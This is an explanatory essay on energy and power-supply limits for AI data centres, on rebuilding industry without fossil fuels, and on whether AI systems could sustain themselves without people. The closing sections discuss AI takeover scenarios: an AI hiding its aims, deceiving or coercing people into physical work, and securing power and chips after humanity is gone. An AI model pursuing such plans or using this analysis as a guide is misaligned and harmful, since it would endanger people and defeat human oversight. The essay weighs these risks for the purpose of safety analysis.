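Spare capacity is a better measure than the length of the queue. Levitt and Giuffre, writing for the data company S&P Global, point out that American coal plants and the main type of gas plant have run at only 50 to 55 per cent of capacity over the past decade, so the grid could supply many more data centres for most of the year. But when supply is tightest, such as on hot summer afternoons, the grid has only about 70 gigawatts to spare. They expect requests for about 85 gigawatts of new data centres by 2030, which would need about 100 gigawatts of capacity including reserves.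 Much of the spare capacity is also in the wrong places.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, is already short of generating capacity. Its December 2025 auction to secure enough power plants for 2027–2028 left it with a reserve of 14.4 per cent, against a target of 20 per cent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States as a whole to have no spare capacity by 2027, after allowing for reserves.

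Better use of existing grids could relieve some of this. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and large users, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, and that new grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. A data centre that used less power when supply was tightest would need less new grid capacity, but Levitt and Giuffre say few companies apart from Google have arranged this on a large scale.

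### Generating power on site

Many developers have stopped waiting for a grid connection and are building power plants next to their data centres. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" power, because it reaches the data centre without passing through the meter that measures supply from the grid. Some sites have no grid connection. At others, developers plan to use on-site power for a few years, then keep the generators as a backup once the grid connection arrives.

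Large turbines have the longest waits, so developers use smaller machines:

- Gas engines work like car engines but produce 0.5 to 20 megawatts each. They take 12 to 24 months to arrive and install.
- Small turbines based on jet engines produce 30 to 115 megawatts and take one to two years.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle has cited a timeline of about 90 days.

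Gas engines are another case in which a crude method can replace a refined one. A typical gas engine turns about 40 per cent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, compared with about 60 per cent for the best large turbine plants, so it burns about 50 per cent more gas for the same output. But chips run equally well on electricity from either. National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* notes that the engine's basic design is more than a century old. It also describes a September 2026 deal in which Anthropic took over $3.4 billion of orders for gas engines and construction work, for up to 1.7 gigawatts.

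An on-site plant also needs more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because some machines will always be out of service and the grid may not be available as backup. The IEA calculates that a reliable gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or over 2.1 gigawatts, for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Some of the extra capacity powers cooling.

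Orders for on-site AI power have grown quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders in September 2026, including about 20 gigawatts ordered between April and June, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026). But they expected on-site plants to be powering only about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of the year.

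Official forecasts are much lower than the order book. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. S&P Global expects 22 to 32 gigawatts of on-site generation, about a quarter of new data-centre capacity over the period. Spare machines explain part of the gap. If developers order 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than they use, 75 gigawatts of machines would meet only 44 to 58 gigawatts of demand. The rest reflects disagreement about how many projects will finish on time. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to the industry and has publicly backed on-site power for a year, so the lower range is a safer basis for planning. But even 15 gigawatts would be about five times what SemiAnalysis expected to be running at the end of 2026.

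### Prices as a test of scarcity

Prices can help show which prerequisite is the binding constraint. A baker who is short of eggs will pay extra for eggs but not for flour. Likewise, a prerequisite is probably limiting buyers if they are paying far more than usual for it, and it isn't limiting them if they can get all they want at the usual price.

By this test, power-plant capacity is scarce. PJM's auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $333 in a few years, and would have reached about $530 without a price cap. Holbrook and colleagues report that one buyer paid 16 per cent above the fixed price for someone else's place in a turbine queue, or 46 per cent with all costs included.

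The test works less well for grid connections, because utilities generally don't sell them to the highest bidder. The fee can stay low while the wait grows to seven years, so the length of the wait is a better sign of scarcity. Several resources can also be scarce at once, because projects run short of different things. The IEA expects fast memory for AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, and more electricity would not help a company that cannot get that memory.

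Prices also limit how much damage a shortage can do. If a substitute is available, a shortage adds at most the extra cost of the substitute, plus the cost of any delay in getting it. Rabobank estimates that on-site power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Taking the middle of each range, on-site power costs 43 per cent more. Rabobank also puts power at 10 to 15 per cent of a data centre's total cost. If power is a share s of the total and on-site supply costs a fraction p more, the total rises by

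s × p = 0.125 × 0.43 = 0.054

or about 5 per cent. The extremes of Rabobank's ranges give anything from 0.5 to 12.5 per cent. These are one bank's estimates, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. With power at 12.5 per cent of the total, on-site electricity would have to cost nine times as much as grid electricity to double the cost of a data centre.

A company that can start earlier will readily pay 5 per cent more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and that the same gigawatt can earn an AI company up to $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. That revenue is probably close to a best case, since not every chip is serving paying customers at top prices. Rabobank says idle chips cost $3–5 billion a year in depreciation and lost revenue. If this refers to a site of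 about a gigawatt, the plant would pay for itself in 12 to 20 months, still much less than a seven-year wait for a grid connection.

The claim that the grid cannot keep up is therefore well supported, but it doesn't follow that AI companies will run out of electricity. A shortage of grid power can delay projects and make them more expensive, but it can stop growth only if the substitutes for grid power run short too.

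### Permits, pipelines and cancelled projects

On-site power plants have their own prerequisites, and Oracle's Project Jupiter, a planned New Mexico site with 1.3 gigawatts of computing equipment, has had trouble with several. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two gas-turbine plants. Under federal rules, a plant of this kind needs a long review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. One plant could have emitted 521 tons, but the developer offered to cap it at 248.9 tons. State officials said they could not enforce a limit so close to 250 tons, and the developer lowered the cap to 245 tons for each plant.

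After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons in all. In August the state's supreme court paused the new permit process. The gas pipeline was also due in August 2026, but by then it did not have an approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues did not expect gas until April or May 2027.

In Memphis, by contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI installed turbines quickly and faced objections afterwards. In July 2025 the county permitted 15 turbines, while critics accused the company of already running many more without proper authorisation. For its next data centre, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi, which let turbines classed as temporary run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The state approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines in March 2026, and opponents are challenging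 the exemption for temporary turbines in federal court. Nearby residents bear the pollution, which the 5 per cent estimate leaves out.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. A quarter of the proposed sites would then reach their planned power. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned for 2026 already faced delays or cancellation, although SemiAnalysis disputes such figures.

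Data centre capacity can grow rapidly even if many projects fail, when developers propose far more than they need. Rabobank counts more than 160 gigawatts of planned data centres in the United States. Building just a quarter of that would add at least 40 gigawatts to the 48 gigawatts the country had in 2025. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months.

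Turbine makers could shorten the queue by building factories, but they are cautious and have mostly added shifts and expanded existing plants. A new factory takes years to pay for itself, and AI companies could change their plans before then. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) says turbine makers' share prices fell in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed used 40 per cent less energy per task. Engine makers are moving faster. INNIO, for example, plans to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030.

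The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that the IEA's forecast for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, even though five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on oil and gas production (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*). The IEA attributes this to bottlenecks in both energy and chips, which have made faster growth less likely. Shortages therefore seem to be holding AI below the level that investors would pay for, but the IEA still expects AI data centres' electricity use to triple between 2025 and 2030.

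### How large one site can get

The largest AI data centres have kept growing despite these problems. Epoch AI tracks the power available to the computing equipment at each site, mainly from satellite images and permits. The figure for the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, rising from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026. By November 2026, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle had reached about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

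The ten-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to only six records, and each estimate of a site's power could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more. Comparing the first record with the November figure gives a doubling time of about 12 months.

Neither rate can last long. The United States uses about 4,200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 480 gigawatts. If the record kept doubling every ten months, a single site would use that much by about 2034. Growth will have to slow well before then, and may slow soon. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the largest that Epoch AI expects in 2028, would use 2,263 megawatts, about half of what the record would be if the trend continued. With planned sites included, the record would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year from now on, instead of 2.3. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because construction plans may change and it may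 have missed some sites.

Slower growth in power would slow the growth of computing by less, because chips are also becoming more efficient. If power grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and efficiency by 1.4, the computing capacity of the largest site still doubles every year, before counting any gains in training methods.

A training run could also use more power than any one site can supply if it were split across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That is more than four times the planned size of the Wisconsin site. Epoch AI still expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

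## Restarting industry without easy fossil fuels

An AI company that cannot get grid power can buy gas engines, because other people run the engine factories and the gas fields. Survivors of a collapse of civilisation might have no such suppliers, and some writers argue that the collapse would therefore be permanent. The first industrial revolution ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and oil later came from shallow wells. People have since burned most of that fuel and dug up the richest ores. Much of what remains lies deep underground or under the sea, so survivors would need industrial equipment to extract the fuel needed to restart industry.

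In this case, the missing capability is industry, which people want, and the danger is that they could not get it back. If the argument is right, a war or pandemic that killed most of the world's population could also end industrial civilisation for good.

In a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, the British astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialise without any coal or oil. His answer, which the Long Now foundation quotes, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015) and Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) include extracts from the essay. Fossil fuels supply heat, motion, electricity and raw material for chemicals, and some of these are much easier to replace than others.

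### High temperatures

Of the things fossil fuels provide, heat is the hardest to replace. Factories need a lot of it to smelt metal, melt glass, make cement and produce fertiliser. Mirrors can focus sunlight to make heat, but Dartnell points out that it is difficult to reach the temperature of a blast furnace this way, and that the mirrors work well only in sunny places.

Electric heating has a different problem. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* explains that a heater hot enough to melt a material tends to destroy itself too, which isn't a concern with fuel because fuel burns up anyway. Steelmakers have worked around this since the early twentieth century by using electric arc furnaces and replacing the carbon rods as they wear away. But an arc furnace needs a lot of power in one place, so survivors could probably run one only near a hydroelectric dam.

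The alternative is to burn another fuel, such as charcoal, which is made by heating wood with very little air until mostly carbon remains. Charcoal burns hot enough to smelt iron, and according to Mongabay's *Green steel and the rise of charcoal* (2006), people have made iron with wood for more than 3,300 years. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) gives Brazil as Dartnell's best modern example. Charcoal from eucalyptus plantations feeds blast furnaces there, which shows that a modern steel industry can run on charcoal. But the plantations also use lorries, machinery and fertiliser from an economy that has oil.

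The amount of land available for growing wood limits how much charcoal can be made. Britain already coppiced its woods, cutting trees such as ash or willow down to a stump and harvesting the new shoots every 5 to 15 years. But its growing population needed more farmland and more firewood from the same land, and from the mid-sixteenth century Britain turned increasingly to coal. Ironmakers later replaced charcoal with coke, a purified form of coal, and *Wood to coal* describes this change as central to the Industrial Revolution.

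### Land for a million tonnes of iron

The area of forest needed to make iron with charcoal is

area = M × c × w / y

where M is the tonnes of iron made each year, c the tonnes of charcoal burned per tonne of iron, w the tonnes of wood per tonne of charcoal, and y the tonnes of wood that a hectare grows in a year.

A modern charcoal furnace burns about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron. EBSCO's *Wood and charcoal as fuel resources* gives about 2.5 kilograms of wood per kilogram of charcoal, though simple kilns can need twice that. Brazilian eucalyptus grows roughly 20 tonnes of dry wood per hectare a year. Dartnell puts ordinary British broadleaf trees at 4 to 5 tonnes an acre, or about 11 tonnes a hectare. The last row of the table assumes an old, wasteful furnace that burns three tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron.

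| Forest and furnace | Area with efficient kilns | Area with simple kilns |
|---|---|---|
| Eucalyptus, modern furnace | 88,000 hectares | 175,000 hectares |
| British coppice, modern furnace | 159,000 hectares | 318,000 hectares |
| British coppice, old furnace | 682,000 hectares | 1,364,000 hectares |

Britain first made a million tonnes of iron in a year in the 1830s. Growing enough wood to make that much iron with charcoal would take about 6 per cent of Great Britain's 23 million hectares with old furnaces and simple kilns, or less than 1 per cent with a modern furnace and efficient kilns. Brazil has more than seven million hectares of eucalyptus. An early industrial society could therefore make all its iron with charcoal, and knowing how to build a good furnace would save it more land than having a tropical climate.

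Charcoal could not easily support today's iron output. The world makes about 1.3 billion tonnes of iron from ore each year. Even with modern furnaces, growing enough wood for the charcoal would take 114 to 413 million hectares, equal to 7 to 27 per cent of the area now used for crops.

The binding constraint is the total demand for heat, since iron was only one use of coal. British mines produced about 50 million tonnes in 1850, according to a draft on recovery from collapse that Luisa Rodriguez later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dartnell reckons that a hectare of coppice supplies as much energy in a year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. Replacing all the coal of 1850 would then have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or 22 to 43 per cent of Great Britain, when farmers needed most of the land for food.

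Dartnell suggests that willow or miscanthus grass could quadruple the yield, which would cut the area to between 5 and 11 per cent. But that would require 40 to 50 tonnes a hectare, more than twice the yield of eucalyptus in Brazil, which looks too high unless much of that weight is water.

### Motion, electricity and chemicals

Mechanical power is easier to replace. Waterwheels and windmills drove machines for centuries before the steam engine, and electric motors can do most of what steam engines did.

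Vehicles and tractors could run on wood gas, a fuel made by heating wood with too little air to burn it completely. In the 1920s, the German engineer Georges Imbert developed a generator that could supply this gas to an ordinary engine with hardly any changes to the engine (Low-tech Magazine, 2010). About 9,000 wood-gas vehicles were running at the end of the 1930s, nearly all in Europe. When the Second World War cut off Sweden's supply of fossil fuel, the country converted 40 per cent of its vehicles to wood, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Generator Gas*.

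Sweden shows how quickly a substitute can spread, but the Swedes already had vehicles, engine parts, workshops and plenty of trees. Works That Work's *Cars that run on wood* describes Berlin in the harsh winter of 1946, when wood-gas cars rusted in the streets while people broke up furniture for firewood.

Survivors could also make electricity with simple equipment. A generator is a magnet turning inside a coil of wire, so a windmill of medieval design can drive one. Rodriguez reports that researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is useful for a village but small by modern standards. By her figures, the average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, and the average American uses 90,000.

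Solar panels would be much harder to make. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Dartnell explained that the panels need silicon almost as pure as the silicon in computer chips. A society would already need advanced industry and plenty of energy to purify it. Panels left over from before the collapse would help for a few decades at most.

Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible?* is more optimistic. It notes that water power, windmills, batteries, electric motors and electric cars all existed by the late 1800s, alongside the first petrol engines. This is good evidence that a society could run its machines without burning fuel in each one, but weaker evidence that it could have reached that stage without coal, because the factories that made those motors and batteries used metal smelted with coal.

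Fossil fuels are also a raw material. Dartnell, quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, notes that products from pesticides to plastics start as compounds in crude oil. Wood can supply some replacements. Andrews and Starr describe how heating it without air, at under 500°C, yields methanol, creosote and turpentine. But the methanol amounts to only one or two per cent of the wood's weight, and a chemical works would compete with ironmakers and drivers for the same trees.

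Survivors could make fertiliser with less fossil fuel than factories use today. Factories now use natural gas to make the hydrogen for nitrogen fertiliser, but Norwegian companies made nitrogen fertiliser with hydroelectric power in the early twentieth century. Phosphorus could come from crushed bones at first and later from rock, which Rodriguez thinks would last several centuries. Sulphur, needed for sulphuric acid, would be harder to find than it once was because miners have emptied most of the easy volcanic deposits. Survivors could also get it from pyrite, a common mineral, but the chemistry is more complicated.

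This is why Dartnell thinks a society without coal would do best in places such as Scandinavia and Canada, which have fast rivers and large forests. Eighteenth-century Britain was a good place to start an industrial revolution mainly because it had coal.

### Metal from the ruins

The claim about used-up ores is much weaker than the claim about fuel. Coal can't be burned twice, but iron can be reused, and most of the iron already mined is in cities, where it is easier to find than ore. Buildings, vehicles and machines now contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel. That would supply a society using a million tonnes a year for 30,000 years, although much of it would rust before then.

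Scrap also saves energy, because someone has already separated the metal from its ore. An arc furnace melts a tonne of steel scrap with about 450 kilowatt-hours, or 1.6 billion joules. The 0.7 tonnes of charcoal needed to smelt a tonne of iron from ore contains about 21 billion joules, 13 times as much. The windmill in Rodriguez's example produces enough energy in a year to melt about 110 tonnes of scrap. Its average output of about 6 kilowatts is too low to run an arc furnace by itself, but a dam could run one.

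Rust removes most of this advantage, since rusted iron has to be smelted again. Even so, Dartnell points out that heavily corroded metal is effectively very rich ore. Survivors a thousand years later could smelt the remains of a skyscraper with the methods of the 1600s. Copper and aluminium last better than steel, and aluminium is especially valuable as scrap because making it from ore takes about 20 times as much energy as melting it.

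Survivors would still have to extract the metal, and steel bars are hard to remove from reinforced concrete. Mixed scrap can also make poor steel. Set concrete is little use except as rubble, so new buildings would need new cement and more heat to make it.

### How much coal is left

Dartnell assumed in his essay that survivors had no coal, but he does not think survivors of a collapse today would lack it. He told 80,000 Hours that oil would be hard to get but plenty of coal remains near the surface in countries such as China and Russia. He made the assumption to explore what would happen if the collapse came in one or two hundred years, or if the survivors lived too far from a surface mine.

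Large amounts of coal still lie close to the surface. Rodriguez gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in Wyoming. In 2018 it was the world's largest coal mine and produced about 100 million tons, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. But the mine uses enormous machines to reach that output, and survivors with picks and horses would dig far less.

Total reserves are much larger. Building the World, a blog at the University of Massachusetts Boston, puts US coal reserves at about 250 billion tonnes, which is 5,000 years' supply at Britain's 1850 rate. *Climate change and longtermism*, a report written for a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, cites estimates of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon in the world's recoverable fossil fuels. It describes burning all of this as unlikely, because that would take big advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown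 in clean energy.

These totals include coal that only a modern mine can reach. Companies usually dig the cheapest coal first, so the coal survivors could use may run out long before the total does. The argument depends most on how much coal a society with simple tools could dig, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of that.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats the risk as a reason to stop burning fossil fuels soon, so that some remain for a later recovery. He has suggested buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground. This would be difficult on American federal land, where companies that lease a mine can lose the lease if they do not mine the coal. In a post about the book, MacAskill (2022) called Dartnell's essay the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of.

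### What the survivors start with

A smaller population would make the shortage of land much less serious at first. If 90 per cent of people died, most farmland would go out of use, and Dartnell expects forest to cover it within a decade or two. Each survivor would have ten times as much land. But if the population then grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to its old size in about 230 years, or in about 115 years at 2 per cent. Survivors would have to industrialise or find another source of heat within a century or two.

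A small population also has fewer specialists. Long Now describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and making the plastic himself. The toaster worked for thirty seconds. A town would do better than one person, but modern industry depends on millions of people with different skills.

Knowledge might partly make up for the lack of easy fossil fuels. The first steam engines wasted about 99 per cent of the energy in their fuel and were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Dartnell doubts that anyone without coal would have bothered to develop them. But survivors who understood engines could skip those early versions. They could also use manuals such as the one LaFontaine and Zimmerman wrote for the American government, which explains how a competent mechanic can build a wood-gas generator.

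Books would probably survive. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But Dartnell says the books in ordinary libraries mostly describe how people do things now, not the steps between simple tools and modern ones. Books also can't pass on much tacit knowledge, and even a Soviet weapons factory that had written instructions and samples needed it. Rodriguez notes that Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make the concrete.

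Time matters because these advantages decay at different rates. In the first few decades, survivors would still have working machines and people who knew how to run them. A century later they might have only books and scrap. After several thousand years they might have little more than rust, although the forests would have grown back long before then.

### Why Rodriguez is more optimistic

Rodriguez wrote her draft in 2019 and 2020, with Dartnell as her supervisor. She considered a severe case in which survivors lose farming as well as industry. Her starting figure was 10,000 years, a guess at how long industrialisation would take on average if history ran again from the start of farming. She then estimated how much faster or slower each difference from the first time would make it:

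| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All combined | 2.7 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined figures gives a recovery time of about 100 to 3,700 years. On the more pessimistic assumption that the first industrial revolution was luckier, she gets 1,000 to 33,000 years.

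Most of the estimated speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls her estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the combined range would be about 0.5 to 9 times the speed of the first industrialisation, so recovery could be slower. Her optimism therefore depends more on what people would remember and value than on how much coal they would find.

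She also put the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent, based on how likely humanity was to survive natural dangers, such as asteroids, for as long as recovery would take. The calculation assumes that people will industrialise again if they survive long enough, so it can't answer Dartnell's question of whether a lack of fuel would stop them.

Dartnell and Rodriguez disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Dartnell assumes the coal is gone and Rodriguez assumes it remains. They also judge recovery by different standards. Rodriguez counts recovery after 3,000 years as a success, although such a slow recovery would be very difficult. Her assumption about coal would be more accurate if civilisation collapsed soon, but Dartnell's might be closer if it collapsed two centuries from now, depending on how much coal people burn before then. Rodriguez also doubts that the remaining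 resources would be enough if civilisation collapsed many times.

When she posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for thousands of years. Burning the remaining coal would then harm a later recovery both by using up the fuel and by damaging the climate in which survivors would have to grow food.

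## Could AI systems survive without human industry?

Unlike people who had to rebuild their machines after a collapse, AI systems left without people would have the machines but almost no hands to run, mend or replace them. Some writers conclude that even a hostile AI would need humanity, because without people it would soon lose the power, parts and chips that keep it running.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably be killing itself too. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. People run the power plants that supply an AI's electricity, and they make and fit replacements for the many parts that break. Its chips last about five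 to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, in which each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of what these companies' engineers know passes from person to person, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

An AI might learn to do all this work. But without practice, it would risk its survival on untested skills, and practice could expose it. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its aims. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must survive to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy both people and itself, as some human murderers do.

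A commenter on the post objected that it overstates the obstacles because its author never tries to solve them from the AI's side. This is a fair complaint about many missing-prerequisite arguments. Anyone who claims that AI needs human industry has to consider what might replace that industry, and how poorly the replacement would work.

### How near is self-sufficient AI?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, proposed a way to make the question precise. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they need, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Ability alone is not enough, so an AI that could run a power station in principle would not qualify if people still ran all the power stations.

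Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. The two set out their reasons in a 2026 conversation chaired by the editor Clara Collier: Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

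Robots are Lee's main reason for doubt. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but they are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which have to apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as radar and lidar make up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars.

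A robot also has to be cheap to run and easy to repair. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small delivery robots already worked well on a university campus when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Once someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable ones.

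Lee also worries about tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that future AI may be able to learn an unfamiliar job by reading about it, doing it badly and improving. The Soviet weapons factory in Kazakhstan is evidence for Lee's side, since its staff succeeded only after the designers came to work beside them, and AI systems with no people left would have no human experts to help them.

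Whether companies will train AI on this work depends on what they would gain. Lee doubts that a chip factory would earn much more without its staff, because he expects most routine jobs there are already automated. Collier replies that a shortage of trained people is one obstacle to building such factories in America. Cotra adds that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. This is a good reason to expect automated chip factories, but it applies less to the thousands of businesses that supply them with ore, chemicals and transport. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the jobs at these suppliers more or less together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays around the same time.

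Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how good their hands are. Lee would especially watch cost and repairs. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while a person does the rest, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people remain essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation. She wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it cannot run without, which she guesses is now tens of millions. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

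The speed of AI research in 2026 makes Cotra's optimism about software plausible. But METR's finding that AI capabilities may be advancing twice as fast as before is not evidence about how long the motor in a robot's elbow lasts. Lee has the better evidence on hardware, because he can point to robots that worked and still took years to spread.

### What cruder substitutes would cost

Automating 99 per cent of an industry does not make it self-sufficient. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that removing people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. A combine harvester does most of the work of a harvest, but it stands idle without a driver. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just about keep a sector going by themselves, however slowly. Self-sufficient AI requires adequacy in every sector it depends on, but not today's efficiency,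 so slow, wasteful methods might be good enough.

Power would be the most urgent problem, because a grid with no operators would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels with batteries are the obvious substitute. The world's panels generated about 2,100 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, more than four times what data centres used in 2025. But the panels are scattered, and many shut down when the grid does, so robots would have to rewire them. A 400-watt panel averages about 60 watts over day, night and the seasons, so one 700-watt H100 chip would need about 12 panels and a battery, plus more for cooling. Without the battery, the chip could run only in daylight, which would cut its output by more than half.

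Spare parts would be easier to get at first. With no people to use them, most of the world's motors, pumps and vehicles would be idle, and robots could take parts from them, though they would need time to find, remove and adapt each one. Rubber and batteries deteriorate even in storage, so after some years robots would have to make new parts. General-purpose machine tools can make many kinds of metal parts, but only one at a time and far more slowly than a specialised factory.

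A robot doesn't need to sleep, so it could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. If it never broke down, it could work at a quarter of a person's speed and get as much done. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. But extra hours don't help with a job the robot can't do at all, and every breakdown takes up another robot's time.

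New chips would be the hardest thing to make, but the AI systems would not need them immediately. If chips last six years in use and keep well in storage, running only a tenth of them at a time could make the stock last about 60 years, though the AI population would be a tenth as large. Chips kept cool and clean may also last longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts estimates. Cotra suggests that the AI systems could first compress themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware.

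AI systems would eventually need a chip factory, and even China, with plenty of people and money, has taken years to copy an EUV machine. A cruder method is to draw the circuit with a beam of electrons instead of printing it with light. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reports that commercial electron-beam writers and similar machines could already make features of 5 to 10 nanometres, but were too slow for mass production. If such a machine took a day to draw a layer that an optical machine prints in 20 seconds, it would take 4,320 of them to match one optical machine. No company would pay for that many. An AI population with no competitors might still use this method, but it would have to build and maintain all 4,320 machines, as well as much of the other equipment a chip factory needs.

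Mining could probably wait the longest. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs people on site to do the jobs machines can't. But the ruins would hold billions of tonnes of already refined metal, as they would for humans recovering from a collapse. Chipmakers use very pure quartz from a few specialised mines. Ordinary quartz is common, and using it instead would take more energy and more purification steps.

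An AI population would therefore have to secure power within weeks, parts and chips within years, and ore within perhaps decades. Today's robots could not meet even the first deadline without help, so AI Impacts is right about present systems. But future systems would not have to rebuild all of industry at once, because they could use what people left behind in the meantime.

### Harm before self-sufficiency

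People are the most capable substitute for robots. Cotra thinks AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while still relying on people for important physical work. Some people might help willingly, while others might be deceived or coerced. She concludes that nobody should wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

AI Impacts considers this possibility and replies that an AI would have to win over everyone in the world with a relevant skill, which is much harder than persuading a chosen few. This reply is weaker if the AI needs fewer people. Lee can imagine AI directing a society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra imagines a version that needs only thousands, and thinks it would be much more dangerous because a small group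 of defectors or captives would be enough.

The number will probably fall for ordinary commercial reasons. If companies automate their factories and power stations to save money, AI systems will practice making chips and maintaining a grid openly, with their owners' approval. AI Impacts expected such practice runs to expose an AI, but in this case an observer would see only normal business.

An AI could do a great deal of harm without surviving afterwards. If it helps someone make a biological weapon, or causes a disaster by mistake, the harm doesn't depend on the AI still having power. Dependence on human industry is a reason to think that a far-sighted AI would not kill everyone while it still needed them, but not that AI is unable to kill a great many people.

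### Growth by self-replication

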